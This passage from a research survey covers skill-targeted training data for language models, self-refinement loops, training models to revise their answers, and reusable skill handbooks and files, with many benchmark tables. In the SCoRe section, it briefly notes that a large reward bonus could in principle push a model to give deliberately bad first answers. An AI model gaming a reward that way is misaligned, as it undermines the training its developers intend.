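In one case, a student model had to find k in a problem about an ellipse. It handled the geometry well and reached √(k − 1)/√k = 1/√k, which gives k = 2, but then concluded that any k would work. The teacher identified the missing skill as equation solving. Choosing practice problems by text similarity would have given the student more ellipse problems instead.

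The table shows scores on 4,000 other MATH problems.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.0% | 44.0% | 55.8% |
| Original problems and solutions | 27.0% | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| Original problems, solutions reworded by the teacher | 27.8% | 45.2% | 56.6% |
| Existing problems, chosen by text similarity | 27.4% | 46.0% | 57.5% |
| Existing problems, chosen by missing skill | 32.4% | 51.5% | 58.4% |
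| New problems, based on text similarity | 28.4% | 48.8% | 56.4% |
| New problems, based on missing skills | 34.5% | 50.2% | 59.4% |

The text-similarity rows are the most useful control because they start from the same flagged problems and use the same amount of training data. Targeting skills did better in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 6.1 points, though chance could explain two of the six, since differences of up to about 2 points may be noise. The advantage also remained after later reinforcement learning on MATH. Llama-3.2-3B reached 52.2% when it first practised existing problems chosen by missing skill, and 45.4% when it went straight to reinforcement learning.

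These controls don't show that each student needs its own profile. The students had mostly the same common gaps, such as solving equations and basic arithmetic, so extra algebra for everyone might have worked just as well. Training each student on another student's profile would test this, but the researchers did not try it.

### Writing questions that need two skills

Skill names can also help make problems harder. Shah, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*, drew random pairs of skills from GPT-4's list, with one skill in each pair from algebra or pre-algebra. A leading model of the time, usually GPT-4 Turbo, then worked through five steps:

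1. It checks that the two skills are different enough.
2. It drafts a question that needs both skills.
3. It attempts the question without seeing the skill names and looks for missing information, contradictions or excessive calculation.
4. It checks the question against seven criteria, including whether both skills are necessary.
5. It solves the question again four times, and the researchers discard the question if all four answers differ.

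One draft asked for the smallest positive integer k such that k³ − k is divisible by both 9 and 10 and the digits of k add up to a prime number. The answer is 89, because 89³ − 89 = 88 × 89 × 90 and 8 + 9 = 17.

Graduate students then reviewed the questions, fixed mistakes and made some questions harder. For example, one draft asked for the smallest and largest prime factors of 15⁴ + 16⁴, which a model can find by brute force. A reviewer changed it to the two smallest prime factors of 23¹⁷ + 17¹⁷. That number is too large to calculate directly, but it is a multiple of 23 + 17 = 40, so 2 and 5 are factors. A quick check rules out 3.

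Most draft questions failed. About 46% of GPT-4 Turbo's questions passed the automatic steps, and reviewers accepted 24% of those they read, so roughly one draft in nine was usable. The most common fault was leaving out one of the skills. For example, Claude 3 Opus was asked to combine geometry with ratios and wrote a question about garden paths that needed no ratios. The final collection, MATH², has 210 questions, and reviewers changed the question, the solution or both in 130 of them.

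### The square relation

Every model did worse on MATH² than on MATH, and most scored close to the square of their MATH score. GPT-4o, for example, solved 77.5% of MATH problems and 60.3% of MATH² questions, and 0.775² is about 0.60. Shah and colleagues explain this with the product baseline, because for random pairs of skills, the product of the two success rates is, on average, the square of the average success rate. They take the pattern as evidence that the questions need two distinct skills.

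However, harder questions could produce the same pattern. MATH problems range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5, and scores on the ordinary level 5 problems are also close to the square.

| Model | All of MATH | Square of that score | MATH² | MATH level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 60.1% | 60.3% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 51.8% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.9% | 48.8% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
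| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9% | 67.1% | 64.8% | 67.0% |

For three of the four models, the level 5 score is closer to the square than the MATH² score is, even though the level 5 problems were not built from random pairs of skills.

The explanation also assumes that an ordinary MATH problem needs one skill. But when GPT-4o labelled the MATH test problems for *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025), it assigned at least two skills to more than 90% of them. The square could still appear if the new questions needed twice as many skills as the old ones, but it wouldn't show that the new questions needed exactly two.

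The reviewers influenced the scores too. They kept only questions they considered hard enough, sometimes after checking how leading models approached them. GPT-4 Turbo solved 57.7% of the questions they left unchanged but 30.0% of those they edited. Its overall score is near the square partly because of how many questions they edited.

Squaring fits less well with a fairer baseline, a sample of MATH problems with the same mix of skills as MATH², on which Shah and colleagues also tested five models. The squares of those scores are 1 to 7 points higher than the models' scores on MATH². This might mean that combining skills adds some difficulty, but with 210 questions the margin of error for a single model is as much as 7 points. Some reasoning models scored higher than the square. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 63.4% of the MATH² questions, while the square of its MATH score is 52.9%.

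### Pairs of skills in instruction data

*Instruct-SkillMix* (Kaur, Park and colleagues, 2024) used the same idea to teach models to follow instructions. GPT-4 Turbo listed topics that people ask about and the skills each topic needs. It then wrote requests and answers that used random pairs of these skills. For one pair, critical thinking and literature, it wrote a request from a teacher planning a unit on American novels.

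After fine-tuning on 4,000 of these examples, which cost less than $600 to make, LLaMA-3-8B had a win rate of 42.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length. Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model scored 22.9%.

Most of the benefit came from listing skills rather than combining them. In a version that took its skills from Alpaca, an older instruction dataset, Mistral-7B scored 27.0% after training on 1,000 single-skill examples and 27.5% after training on 1,000 examples that each combined two skills. Training on the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples gave 10.1%. But an older version of GPT-4 wrote the Alpaca answers, so a better teacher model may explain part of that difference.

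### Breaking scores down by skill

Skill labels can also make existing benchmarks more informative. *SkillEval* covers 3,811 models and 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini lists the skills each question needs, and an algorithm merges the 13,276 different phrases it lists into 100 skills. A statistical model then estimates each language model's ability at each skill from that model's right and wrong answers.

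Three people with engineering degrees checked 780 of the labels and, by majority vote, accepted 83.6%. They judged only whether a question needed the skill on its label and did not check for missing skills. When the researchers retrained the statistical model from different starting points, its estimates for each skill stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.96.

A better test is whether the profiles help choose a model for each new question, because profiles that measured only general strength would always favor the strongest model. Choosing by profile gave 65.7% correct answers, compared with 61.6% for always using the strongest model and 62.1% for using the model that did best on the ten most similar questions. The profiles therefore seem to capture differences between models beyond general strength. They were slightly worse at predicting individual answers than a method with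 unnamed dimensions (67.6% correct compared with 69.4%).

Other breakdowns use broader categories. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) looked for statistical patterns in scores across many tasks and found eight skills, such as understanding long documents. It used language models only to name the skills. In *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (2026), a language model divides credit for each benchmark among eight skills. For success on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, it gives 40% of the credit to logic, 30% to coding and 30% to using tools. The division is the same for every model, so it can't explain why a particular model failed.

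*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that models often rank differently on individual competencies in machine learning than they do on average. Chance would cause some of these differences, especially for competencies with few questions.

### How accurate the diagnoses are

When a model fails a question, a list of the skills the question needs does not show which one the model lacked. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) infers the missing skills from the model's pattern of right and wrong answers, assuming that solving a question requires every skill on its label. This assumption causes errors when one skill can substitute for another, as in *SkillEval*'s question about Urdu dialogue.

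The teacher in *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* has more information because it reads the student's solution, but the evidence for its accuracy is weak. GPT-4o-mini judged 70% of its own diagnoses correct on review. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with 43% of the missing skills GPT-4o-mini named. Random choices would agree about 14% of the time, since each diagnosis picks two or three skills from a list of about 18. The two models could still agree because they share a mistake, or disagree because they describe the same error differently.

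The step that flags solutions for diagnosis also makes errors. In a check with Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 30% of the flagged solutions had the right answer. Some of these may have contained bad reasoning, but the teacher also has to recognise when no skill is missing.

### Diagnosing oneself

*Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* suggests that a model might be able to teach itself, since the teacher, GPT-4o-mini, scored only 13 points higher on MATH than the student, Qwen2.5-3B. The paper did not test this, but later work suggests that the diagnosing model does not have to be strong. In *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote mathematics questions and another, Qwen3-8B, learned from them. A third model compared the learner's failed solutions with solutions that reached the learner's most common answer, and recorded the cause of each failure, such as forgetting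 to check whether a solution is allowed. New questions then targeted the frequent causes.

Without targeted questions, the learner averaged 69.5% on five mathematics tests. It averaged 70.1% with only targeted questions and 72.3% with a mixture. The diagnosing model had 4 billion weights, half as many as the learner, and replacing it with a model of 235 billion raised the average by only one point. However, comparing two solutions may be easier than finding a mistake in one, and the diagnosing model was still separate from the learner.

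*SkillMentor* (Bao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing a model with a separate teacher. A mentor model looks for an agent's recurring failures and writes short instructions to prevent them, while the agent's weights stay fixed. The table shows success rates for the agent Qwen3.5-4B on AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps) and BFCLv3 (calls to software functions).

| Mentor | AppWorld | BFCLv3 |
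|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, prompted | 29.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash, prompted | 31.8% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted | 33.5% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained as a mentor | 35.1% | 59.6% |

With a copy of itself as mentor, the agent gained roughly half as much as it did with the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. After the small model was trained to be a mentor, the agent gained more than it had with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the small model's size was not the main obstacle. These scores combine finding a weakness with writing a useful remedy, so the larger models may only be better at writing instructions.

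The results also don't suggest that the copy had privileged access to its own weaknesses. Instructions written for a different agent, Gemma-7B, raised Qwen3.5-4B's AppWorld score to 35.6%, slightly more than those written for Qwen3.5-4B itself. Instructions written for MiMo-7B raised it only to 31.0%, but several models evidently shared many of the weaknesses the mentor found.

A direct test would give a model and an equally capable outsider the same failed solutions and the same list of skills. The model's results on new problems could then show which of them had correctly named the skills it lacks. None of these studies made that comparison.

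## Drafting, judging and revising an answer

People often ask a chatbot to improve an answer it has just given. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that users ask for some kind of revision in about one in ten requests in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A model can also work in a refinement loop, in which it drafts, judges and revises an answer without a user asking for changes. It then has to find and repair the faults in a single answer, rather than find a pattern across hundreds.

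### The loop step by step

A lot of later work builds on the loop in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). One model drafts an answer, judges it and revises it, with a different prompt for each step and no change to its weights.

1. The model sees the task and writes a first draft.
2. It sees the task and its latest draft, and writes feedback on the draft.
3. The loop ends if the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score, or after four rounds. The latest draft is then the answer.
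4. Otherwise, the model sees the task and all its drafts so far, each with its feedback, and writes a new draft. The loop returns to step 2.

The prompts include examples of good feedback, each with a specific fault and a suggested fix. In one case, the task was to write a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n. The first draft added them one at a time. The feedback was that this was slow and that the program should use the formula n(n + 1)/2, which the next draft did.

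Judging and revising its own drafts raised GPT-4's score from 15% to 45% on writing a sentence with up to 30 required concepts, but only from 92.9% to 93.1% on grade-school mathematics. The judging step failed in mathematics. ChatGPT found nothing wrong with 94% of its solutions, although about a quarter of them were wrong. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gains exceeded 5 points.

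Even a large gain from revision may only make up for an unclear first prompt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the sentence-writing test and noticed that the feedback prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without revision, and revising those drafts lowered the score to 75.1%.

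### Three abilities in one loop

The loop requires a model to write a draft, judge it and revise it based on that judgement. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, treats the critic and the reviser as separate functions. The critic takes a task and an answer and returns feedback, and the reviser uses all three to write a new answer. Different models can fill the two roles, which lets researchers test one ability while holding the other fixed.

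Even within one model, the ability to recognise wrong answers can differ from the ability to correct them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, collected wrong answers to school mathematics problems from three older models. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong answers as wrong but corrected only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%, probably by solving some of the problems again from scratch. GPT-3.5's 82% is hard to interpret because Li tested recognition only on wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would score 100%.

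Finding the wrong step in an answer is harder than suspecting that the answer is wrong. When Li gave the models their own guesses about which step was wrong, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 27% to 15% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29% to 13%. The guesses may have been poor or kept the models too close to their original reasoning.

### The arithmetic of one revision

Revision can repair wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Let a be the accuracy of the first drafts, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

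accuracy after revision = a + f(1 − a) − s·a

Suppose that revision fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. A model with 60 right answers out of 100 fixes 8 of the other 40 and spoils 6 of the 60, so its accuracy rises to 62%. A model with 80 right answers fixes 4 and spoils 8, so its accuracy falls to 76%. Gains and losses balance when f(1 − a) = s·a, which gives

a = f/(f + s) = 0.2/0.3 = 2/3

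With these rates, revision helps a model that starts below two-thirds and harms one that starts above it. Repeated revision would bring both models closer to two-thirds, with the stronger one falling from 80% to 76% and then to 73.2%. In practice the rates change from round to round, because the easiest errors disappear first.

The share of wrong answers that a model fixes when revising means little without the share of right answers that it spoils. If a model ignores its drafts and tries every problem again, with the same 60% chance of solving each one, it will fix 60% of its wrong answers and spoil 40% of its right ones, and its accuracy will stay at 60%. Judgement makes a difference only if the model changes wrong answers more readily than right ones.

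### Unaided revision in 2023

Huang and colleagues tested whether models could correct their reasoning without external feedback. On 200 grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and to 89.0% after two. A model that starts at 95.5% has about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so it breaks even only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is about 21 times the share of right answers it spoils. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell further on a multiple-choice test of common sense, from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round. The wrong options were often loosely relevant to the question, and a prompt to look for problems seems to have pushed the model towards them. The prompt's wording mattered less for GPT-4 Turbo on the mathematics problems, where a milder request to verify the answer lowered its accuracy by only half a point.

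Earlier studies had reported large gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Correct answers were therefore never revised, so accuracy could not fall. Under the same conditions, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5%, and GPT-3.5's reached 89.7% on the common-sense test. Luck could account for most of GPT-3.5's gain. The questions have five options, so a model that picked an untried option at random after each wrong answer would fix half its errors in two rounds and reach about 88%.

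Revision also takes extra computation, which a model could instead use to generate more separate answers. In one experiment, copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's solutions and reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per problem. Taking the most common of nine separate answers gave 88.2%.

A survey the following year, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), similarly found that no earlier study had shown that prompting a model for feedback on its own answers works for tasks in general. Revision worked with reliable external feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, or on a few unusually suitable tasks.

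### When checking is easier than solving

A model might judge its answers well when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, substituting a solution back into an equation is quick and exposes any error. But checking a claim about an obscure historical event may require the same knowledge as answering the question, so a model that lacked that knowledge when answering will also lack it when checking.

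*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) included SAT as an extreme case. A SAT problem is a list of clauses, such as "A is true or B is false", and the task is to set each of many variables to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the clauses.

The table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a hard reasoning test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The published figures give fixed and spoiled answers as shares of all questions. The table instead gives fixed answers as a share of those initially wrong and spoiled answers as a share of those initially right, as the formula requires.

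| Model and test | First answer | After revision | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% | 88% |

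Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with sampling more answers, but answering again from scratch can't easily explain the SAT results. Mistral Large solved only about a third of the problems at first, so fresh attempts should have replaced many of its right answers with wrong ones. Revision did this to only 6% of its right answers and corrected half of its wrong ones, which suggests that the model could tell which were which.

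Claude Haiku 4.5's results on SAT and BBEH are harder to compare because the procedures differed. The model revised its SAT answers directly, but on BBEH it had to write a critique first, which may have encouraged unnecessary changes. Comparing different kinds of BBEH question gives better evidence, since the procedure was the same for all of them. Two language models rated how easy each kind of question was to check, and the ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average gain from revision. The questions that needed the most reasoning also tended to gain more.

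Some tasks, such as the game Codenames, have no clear standard to check an answer against. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89, while the other four models improved.

### What grading criteria add

Most of these tests have short answers, but people often ask models to revise essays, reports and advice. *RefineBench* includes such work in its 1,000 problems, which range from California bar exam questions to university essays and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, which GPT-4.1 uses to grade the answers. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion. Models had up to five turns, including the first draft, and could stop early when revising without help.

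| Gemini 2.5 Pro's help after the first draft | First draft | Second turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 30.7% | 31.3% |
| All the grading criteria | 29.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Only the criteria its draft failed | 29.5% | 76.4% | 94.7% |

Other leading models followed the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 20.8% unaided but reached 98.4% with the list of failed criteria. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often make a correction but can't identify what needs correcting. When given only half of the criteria, the models met most of those and made little progress on the rest.

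The full checklist doesn't show which criteria the draft failed, so Gemini still had to compare the two. With the checklist, it achieved most of the improvement over unaided revision that it achieved with a list of the failed criteria. Working out what the standard requires therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle to revision than comparing a draft with a known standard.

That may be only partly a failure of judgement. A checklist for a law question also gives the model the points a complete answer should cover, so some of the gain may come from better instructions, as it did in the sentence-writing test that Huang and colleagues repeated. Researchers could test this by giving Gemini the checklist before its first draft. If its first drafts then passed about 75% of the time, revision would explain little of the improvement.

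The strict pass mark also magnifies small differences. If a typical answer had to meet ten criteria to pass, and success on each were independent, a pass rate of 29.5% would mean meeting about 89% of the criteria, and a pass rate of 75.8% about 97%.

### Holding the feedback fixed

Good feedback does not guarantee a good revision. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer and, for some tests, a full solution. The feedback explained what was wrong, and a filter removed the final answer if the feedback revealed it. The models had up to ten rounds of revision and revised only wrong answers, so their accuracy could not fall.

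The models improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers compared them with a target, the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the sound feedback it received. Even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below this target on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 3 to 8 points below it on difficult science questions.

Another model then classified the remaining failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, on four of the tests. It attributed 63–100% of them to the solver not using clear and accurate feedback, and people who checked a sample agreed with 96% of its classifications. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after being told they were wrong. Forcing them to avoid earlier answers helped, but they still fell short of the target. The researchers found no link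 between this resistance to feedback and the models' initial confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps.

"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of these failures. In one test, models had to multiply five-digit numbers in base 16, and none exceeded 20% accuracy. A model can identify its mistake and still be unable to do the calculation. The feedback was also imperfect, and each solver began from its own draft, so some may have had harder mistakes to fix.

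### Holding the draft fixed as well

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used requirements that a program can check, to remove uncertainty about the feedback. One task is to write a text of an exact length that includes certain phrases. The program reports the current and required word counts, how many words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. Other tasks require words in specified positions or limit sentence length. The researchers tested 19 models on three kinds of task, with 480 cases of each kind and up to eight revisions per case.

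Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.0% and Qwen3.7 Plus scored 69.0%. Among the smaller models, size did not reliably predict success. Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.8%, while Qwen3 32B scored 56.0%.

A model could do well here just by writing better first drafts, so the researchers gave pairs of models the same draft to revise in 240 of the exact-length cases. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 76.2% of its own drafts. The table shows the results when it exchanged drafts with three other small models.

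| Other model | Other model revises Llama's drafts | Other model revises its own drafts | Llama revises the other model's drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.8% | 25.4% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.1% | 15.8% | 84.6% |
| GLM-4 9B | 12.9% | 8.3% | 85.4% |

The models had the same draft and the same rules for feedback, so neither drafting nor judging can explain why Llama did so much better. The remaining explanation is that Llama is better at turning an instruction such as "delete eight words" into the right edit. This is strong evidence that models differ in how well they act on feedback, at least for this task. But Llama may be better at controlling the length of a text without being better at revision in general. It scored only 50.8% on the tasks about words and their positions.

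In tests that kept the draft fixed and varied the requested change in length, Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for requests between deleting 10 words and adding 20. Other models changed the length in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

In 79–90% of failed attempts, depending on the kind of task, the model also produced an exact copy of an earlier draft. Madaan and colleagues had kept old drafts in the prompt so that a model could avoid repeating its mistakes, but this record can instead encourage repetition. Deleting the earlier exchanges from selected exact-length cases in which Llama 3.1 8B was repeating itself made the model 42 percentage points more likely to write something new on the next turn, but raised its final success rate by only 11 points, to 21.7%. For some other models and tasks, deleting the record made repetition more likely.

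### Training a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach a model to revise its own answers. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when a prompt said its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. The model corrected about 10% of its wrong answers but changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision would have left accuracy unchanged only if the model had started at 24%.

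Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections did not solve the problem. One model trained on pairs of wrong and right solutions gained only 1.8 points from revision. A model also trained on pairs in which both solutions were right, to discourage needless changes, did not correct any wrong answers or make any right ones wrong.

The model was also practising on mistakes that were no longer its own. As training went on, it became better at correcting solutions by the original model and worse at correcting those it now produced. The same problem appeared in programming. Fine-tuning a different Gemini model raised its success at repairing programs by another model, PaLM 2, from 47.3% to 59.8%, but its score when revising its own programs fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

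Ordinary reinforcement learning had a different weakness. A model can earn full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it, so it has little reason to learn revision. Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, counters this in two stages. The first stage rewards right second answers while keeping the first answers close to the original model's, so there are still mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

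bonus = α × (second answer's score − first answer's score)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If α is 2, changing a wrong answer to a right one adds a bonus of 2, and changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 2. An answer that stays right or stays wrong gets no bonus. The accuracy of first answers rose to 60.0%, although a large bonus could in principle favour deliberately bad ones.

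After revision, the model's accuracy reached 64.4%. It now fixed 14.5% of wrong answers and spoiled 2.3% of right ones, which raises the starting accuracy at which revision stops helping from 24% to 86%. At a starting accuracy of 60%, revision would have lowered accuracy by 14 points at the old rates and raises it by 4.4 at the new ones. About nine-tenths of that difference comes from spoiling fewer right answers.

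A comparison with ordinary training suggests that skill at revising is partly separate from skill at solving problems. A model that practised only single answers got 61.8% of its first answers right, slightly more than SCoRe, but revision lowered its score to 59.4%. Revision raised SCoRe's score, and greater skill at mathematics can't explain the difference. Revision also helped SCoRe when the total number of solutions per problem was fixed at 32. Writing 32 solutions and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16, revising each once and then taking the most common answer raised it by 10.5.

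The method may not transfer easily. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, applied SCoRe to two other models. Qwen3-8B's average score on ten tests rose from 60.9% to 64.0%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 55.9% to 48.2%. Differences in how the researchers carried out the training may be responsible.

Han and colleagues train a model to revise its answer while still writing it. Training rewards an answer with revisions if it scores above the model's average for answers without them, and penalises it if the revisions do harm or make no difference. The method raised Qwen3-8B's average score by 8.2 points and shortened its answers by about 40%. Prompting Qwen2.5-7B to do the same without training lowered its average to 40.2%. Because the model writes no separate first draft, there is no way to count how many answers revision fixed or spoiled, so some of the gain may come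 from better reasoning in general.

*FBOS-RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes acting on feedback a separate training goal, mainly as a way to make the model better at the task. A program identifies the flaws in each attempt, and the model tries again. Training improves both the model's use of feedback and its answers without feedback. On a travel-planning test, Qwen3-14B trained this way matched the best score from ordinary reinforcement learning with fewer than half as many attempts, and its own best score was about 6% higher in relative terms.

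### Revision inside reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, often checking and correcting themselves as they go. Telling them to revise is then telling them to review their work a second time. In RefineBench, DeepSeek-R1 often tried alternatives and checked its steps during the first turn. In later turns its reasoning was about 70% shorter, and it mostly confirmed its earlier answer. Its pass rate went from 8.1% to 7.9% over five turns.

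A second review can still lower accuracy. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one round of Self-Refine on five sets of puzzles and mathematics problems. Average accuracy fell from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's largest drop, from 85% to 52%, was on a puzzle that asks for a way to make 24 from four numbers. Solutions to this puzzle can be checked with simple arithmetic, but that does not help if the model fails to check them carefully.

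Wan and colleagues got better results by having the model restate the task's key quantities and constraints in a template before revising its answer. This raised the average to 78% for o3-mini and 72% for DeepSeek-R1. The template may have helped the models solve the problems again from scratch rather than find their mistakes.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model that Stav and colleagues tested, rarely spoiled a right answer when it revised its work unaided. On BBEH questions without answer options, it fixed about 9% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 0.5% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3%. Its break-even point, the starting accuracy above which revision would do more harm than good, is about 95%, so revision was safe for it but brought only a small gain. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are newer, but they had exact feedback when they achieved their near-perfect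 results, which are therefore weak evidence of how well they find their own mistakes.

The gains may be small because strong models have already corrected their simpler errors. Li suggests that the remaining errors are mistakes in understanding the problem, which are harder to see on rereading than slips in arithmetic. The evidence for this is thin, because the strongest model in that study made only 30 errors and corrected five. It may be better to use the same computation for more reasoning before the first answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on RefineBench when it reasoned for longer, but later turns added little however long it reasoned.

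## Writing skills down for later use

While revising an answer, a model may work out a formula or a check that would also help with other problems. This discovery is lost when the conversation ends unless the model writes it down. The model can then use the notes in later tasks without any change to its weights. Researchers have mainly studied short instructions for mathematics problems and longer files of procedures for agents.

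### A handbook of behaviours

Reasoning models often re-derive the same result for each problem that needs it. To avoid this, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Reuse*, had a model build a handbook of "behaviours" from its own solutions. Each behaviour has a name, like a skill label, and a one-line instruction. For example, "systematic_counting" is an instruction to count possibilities digit by digit, without missing cases or counting any twice.

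The model builds the handbook in three steps:

1. It solves a problem and keeps its full reasoning.
2. It reviews the reasoning for mistakes and looks for general rules that would have made the solution shorter or more reliable.
3. It turns the review into named instructions and adds them to the handbook.

A program then puts relevant entries in the prompt for each new problem. In one problem, the model had to find the probability that the product of two dice is a multiple of 5. Each die shows a 5 in 6 of the 36 outcomes, but adding these counts the double 5 twice. The model applied an entry about overlapping events and subtracted the overlap, which gives 11/36.

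R1-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model, wrote the handbook's 785 entries from 1,000 problems in the MATH collection. When the prompt included entries on the right topic, R1-Llama-70B and Qwen3-32B were about as accurate as without them, or more accurate. Solutions used up to 46% fewer tokens across this test and others on competition problems. The entries make the prompt longer, but a model reads text faster and more cheaply than it writes it.

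The comparison was with ordinary prompting, so a list of textbook formulas might have saved just as much. Some entries are standard formulas, such as the one for the area of a circle. The MATH handbook drew on all the model's solutions, right or wrong, so the savings didn't depend on checking the answers first.

Didolkar and colleagues also compared behaviours with critique and revision on competition problems from AIME 2024. In critique and revision, the model read one earlier attempt and tried to improve it. To use behaviours, it made 16 attempts, extracted behaviours from them and tried the problem again with only the behaviours in its prompt. Accuracy was up to 10% higher with behaviours, and the advantage grew when the model could write longer answers.

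This comparison favours behaviours because they came from 16 attempts instead of one. The model also wrote more tokens in its final answers when it used the behaviours. Because the behaviours came from the same problem the model was solving, the result is weak evidence that they help with new problems.

Models can also absorb behaviours through training. The researchers fine-tuned four smaller models on solutions that R1-Llama-70B had written with behaviours in its prompt. Without any handbook, these models did better on competition problems than copies trained on R1-Llama-70B's ordinary solutions. The two training sets had similar shares of correct answers (44.4% and 42.7%), so more accurate training data doesn't explain the gain.

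### What a skill file contains

Agents use longer notes called skill files, in a format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025. The main document, SKILL.md, gives the skill's name and a one-line description, then the procedure.

The agent loads these parts in stages. It first sees only the names and descriptions of the available skills. If one seems relevant, it opens the full document, and it turns to any scripts or reference documents only when it needs them. Li and colleagues found that a typical SKILL.md is about 1,200 tokens long, so reading a library of 50 skills in full would take about 60,000 tokens. The one-line description therefore matters a great deal, because the agent won't read the procedure if it doesn't recognise the skill as relevant.

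Public collections held about two million written skills by spring 2026, counting duplicates across sources. Most are simple, and about 60% consist of only a SKILL.md document. Their quality varies, with an average score of 6.2 on a 12-point scale for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples.

### How much human-written files help

The SkillsBench test by Li and colleagues has 87 tasks, each with skill files that people wrote or selected. The files contain expertise for a class of problems, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to the task. The task instructions don't say which file to use. In the latest results, the researchers ran each task three times with and without the files, using 18 combinations of model and harness.

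The files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination of model and harness improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness had the highest score, 67.3%. The gains also differed by subject.

| Domain | Gain in points | With files | Without files | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
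| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
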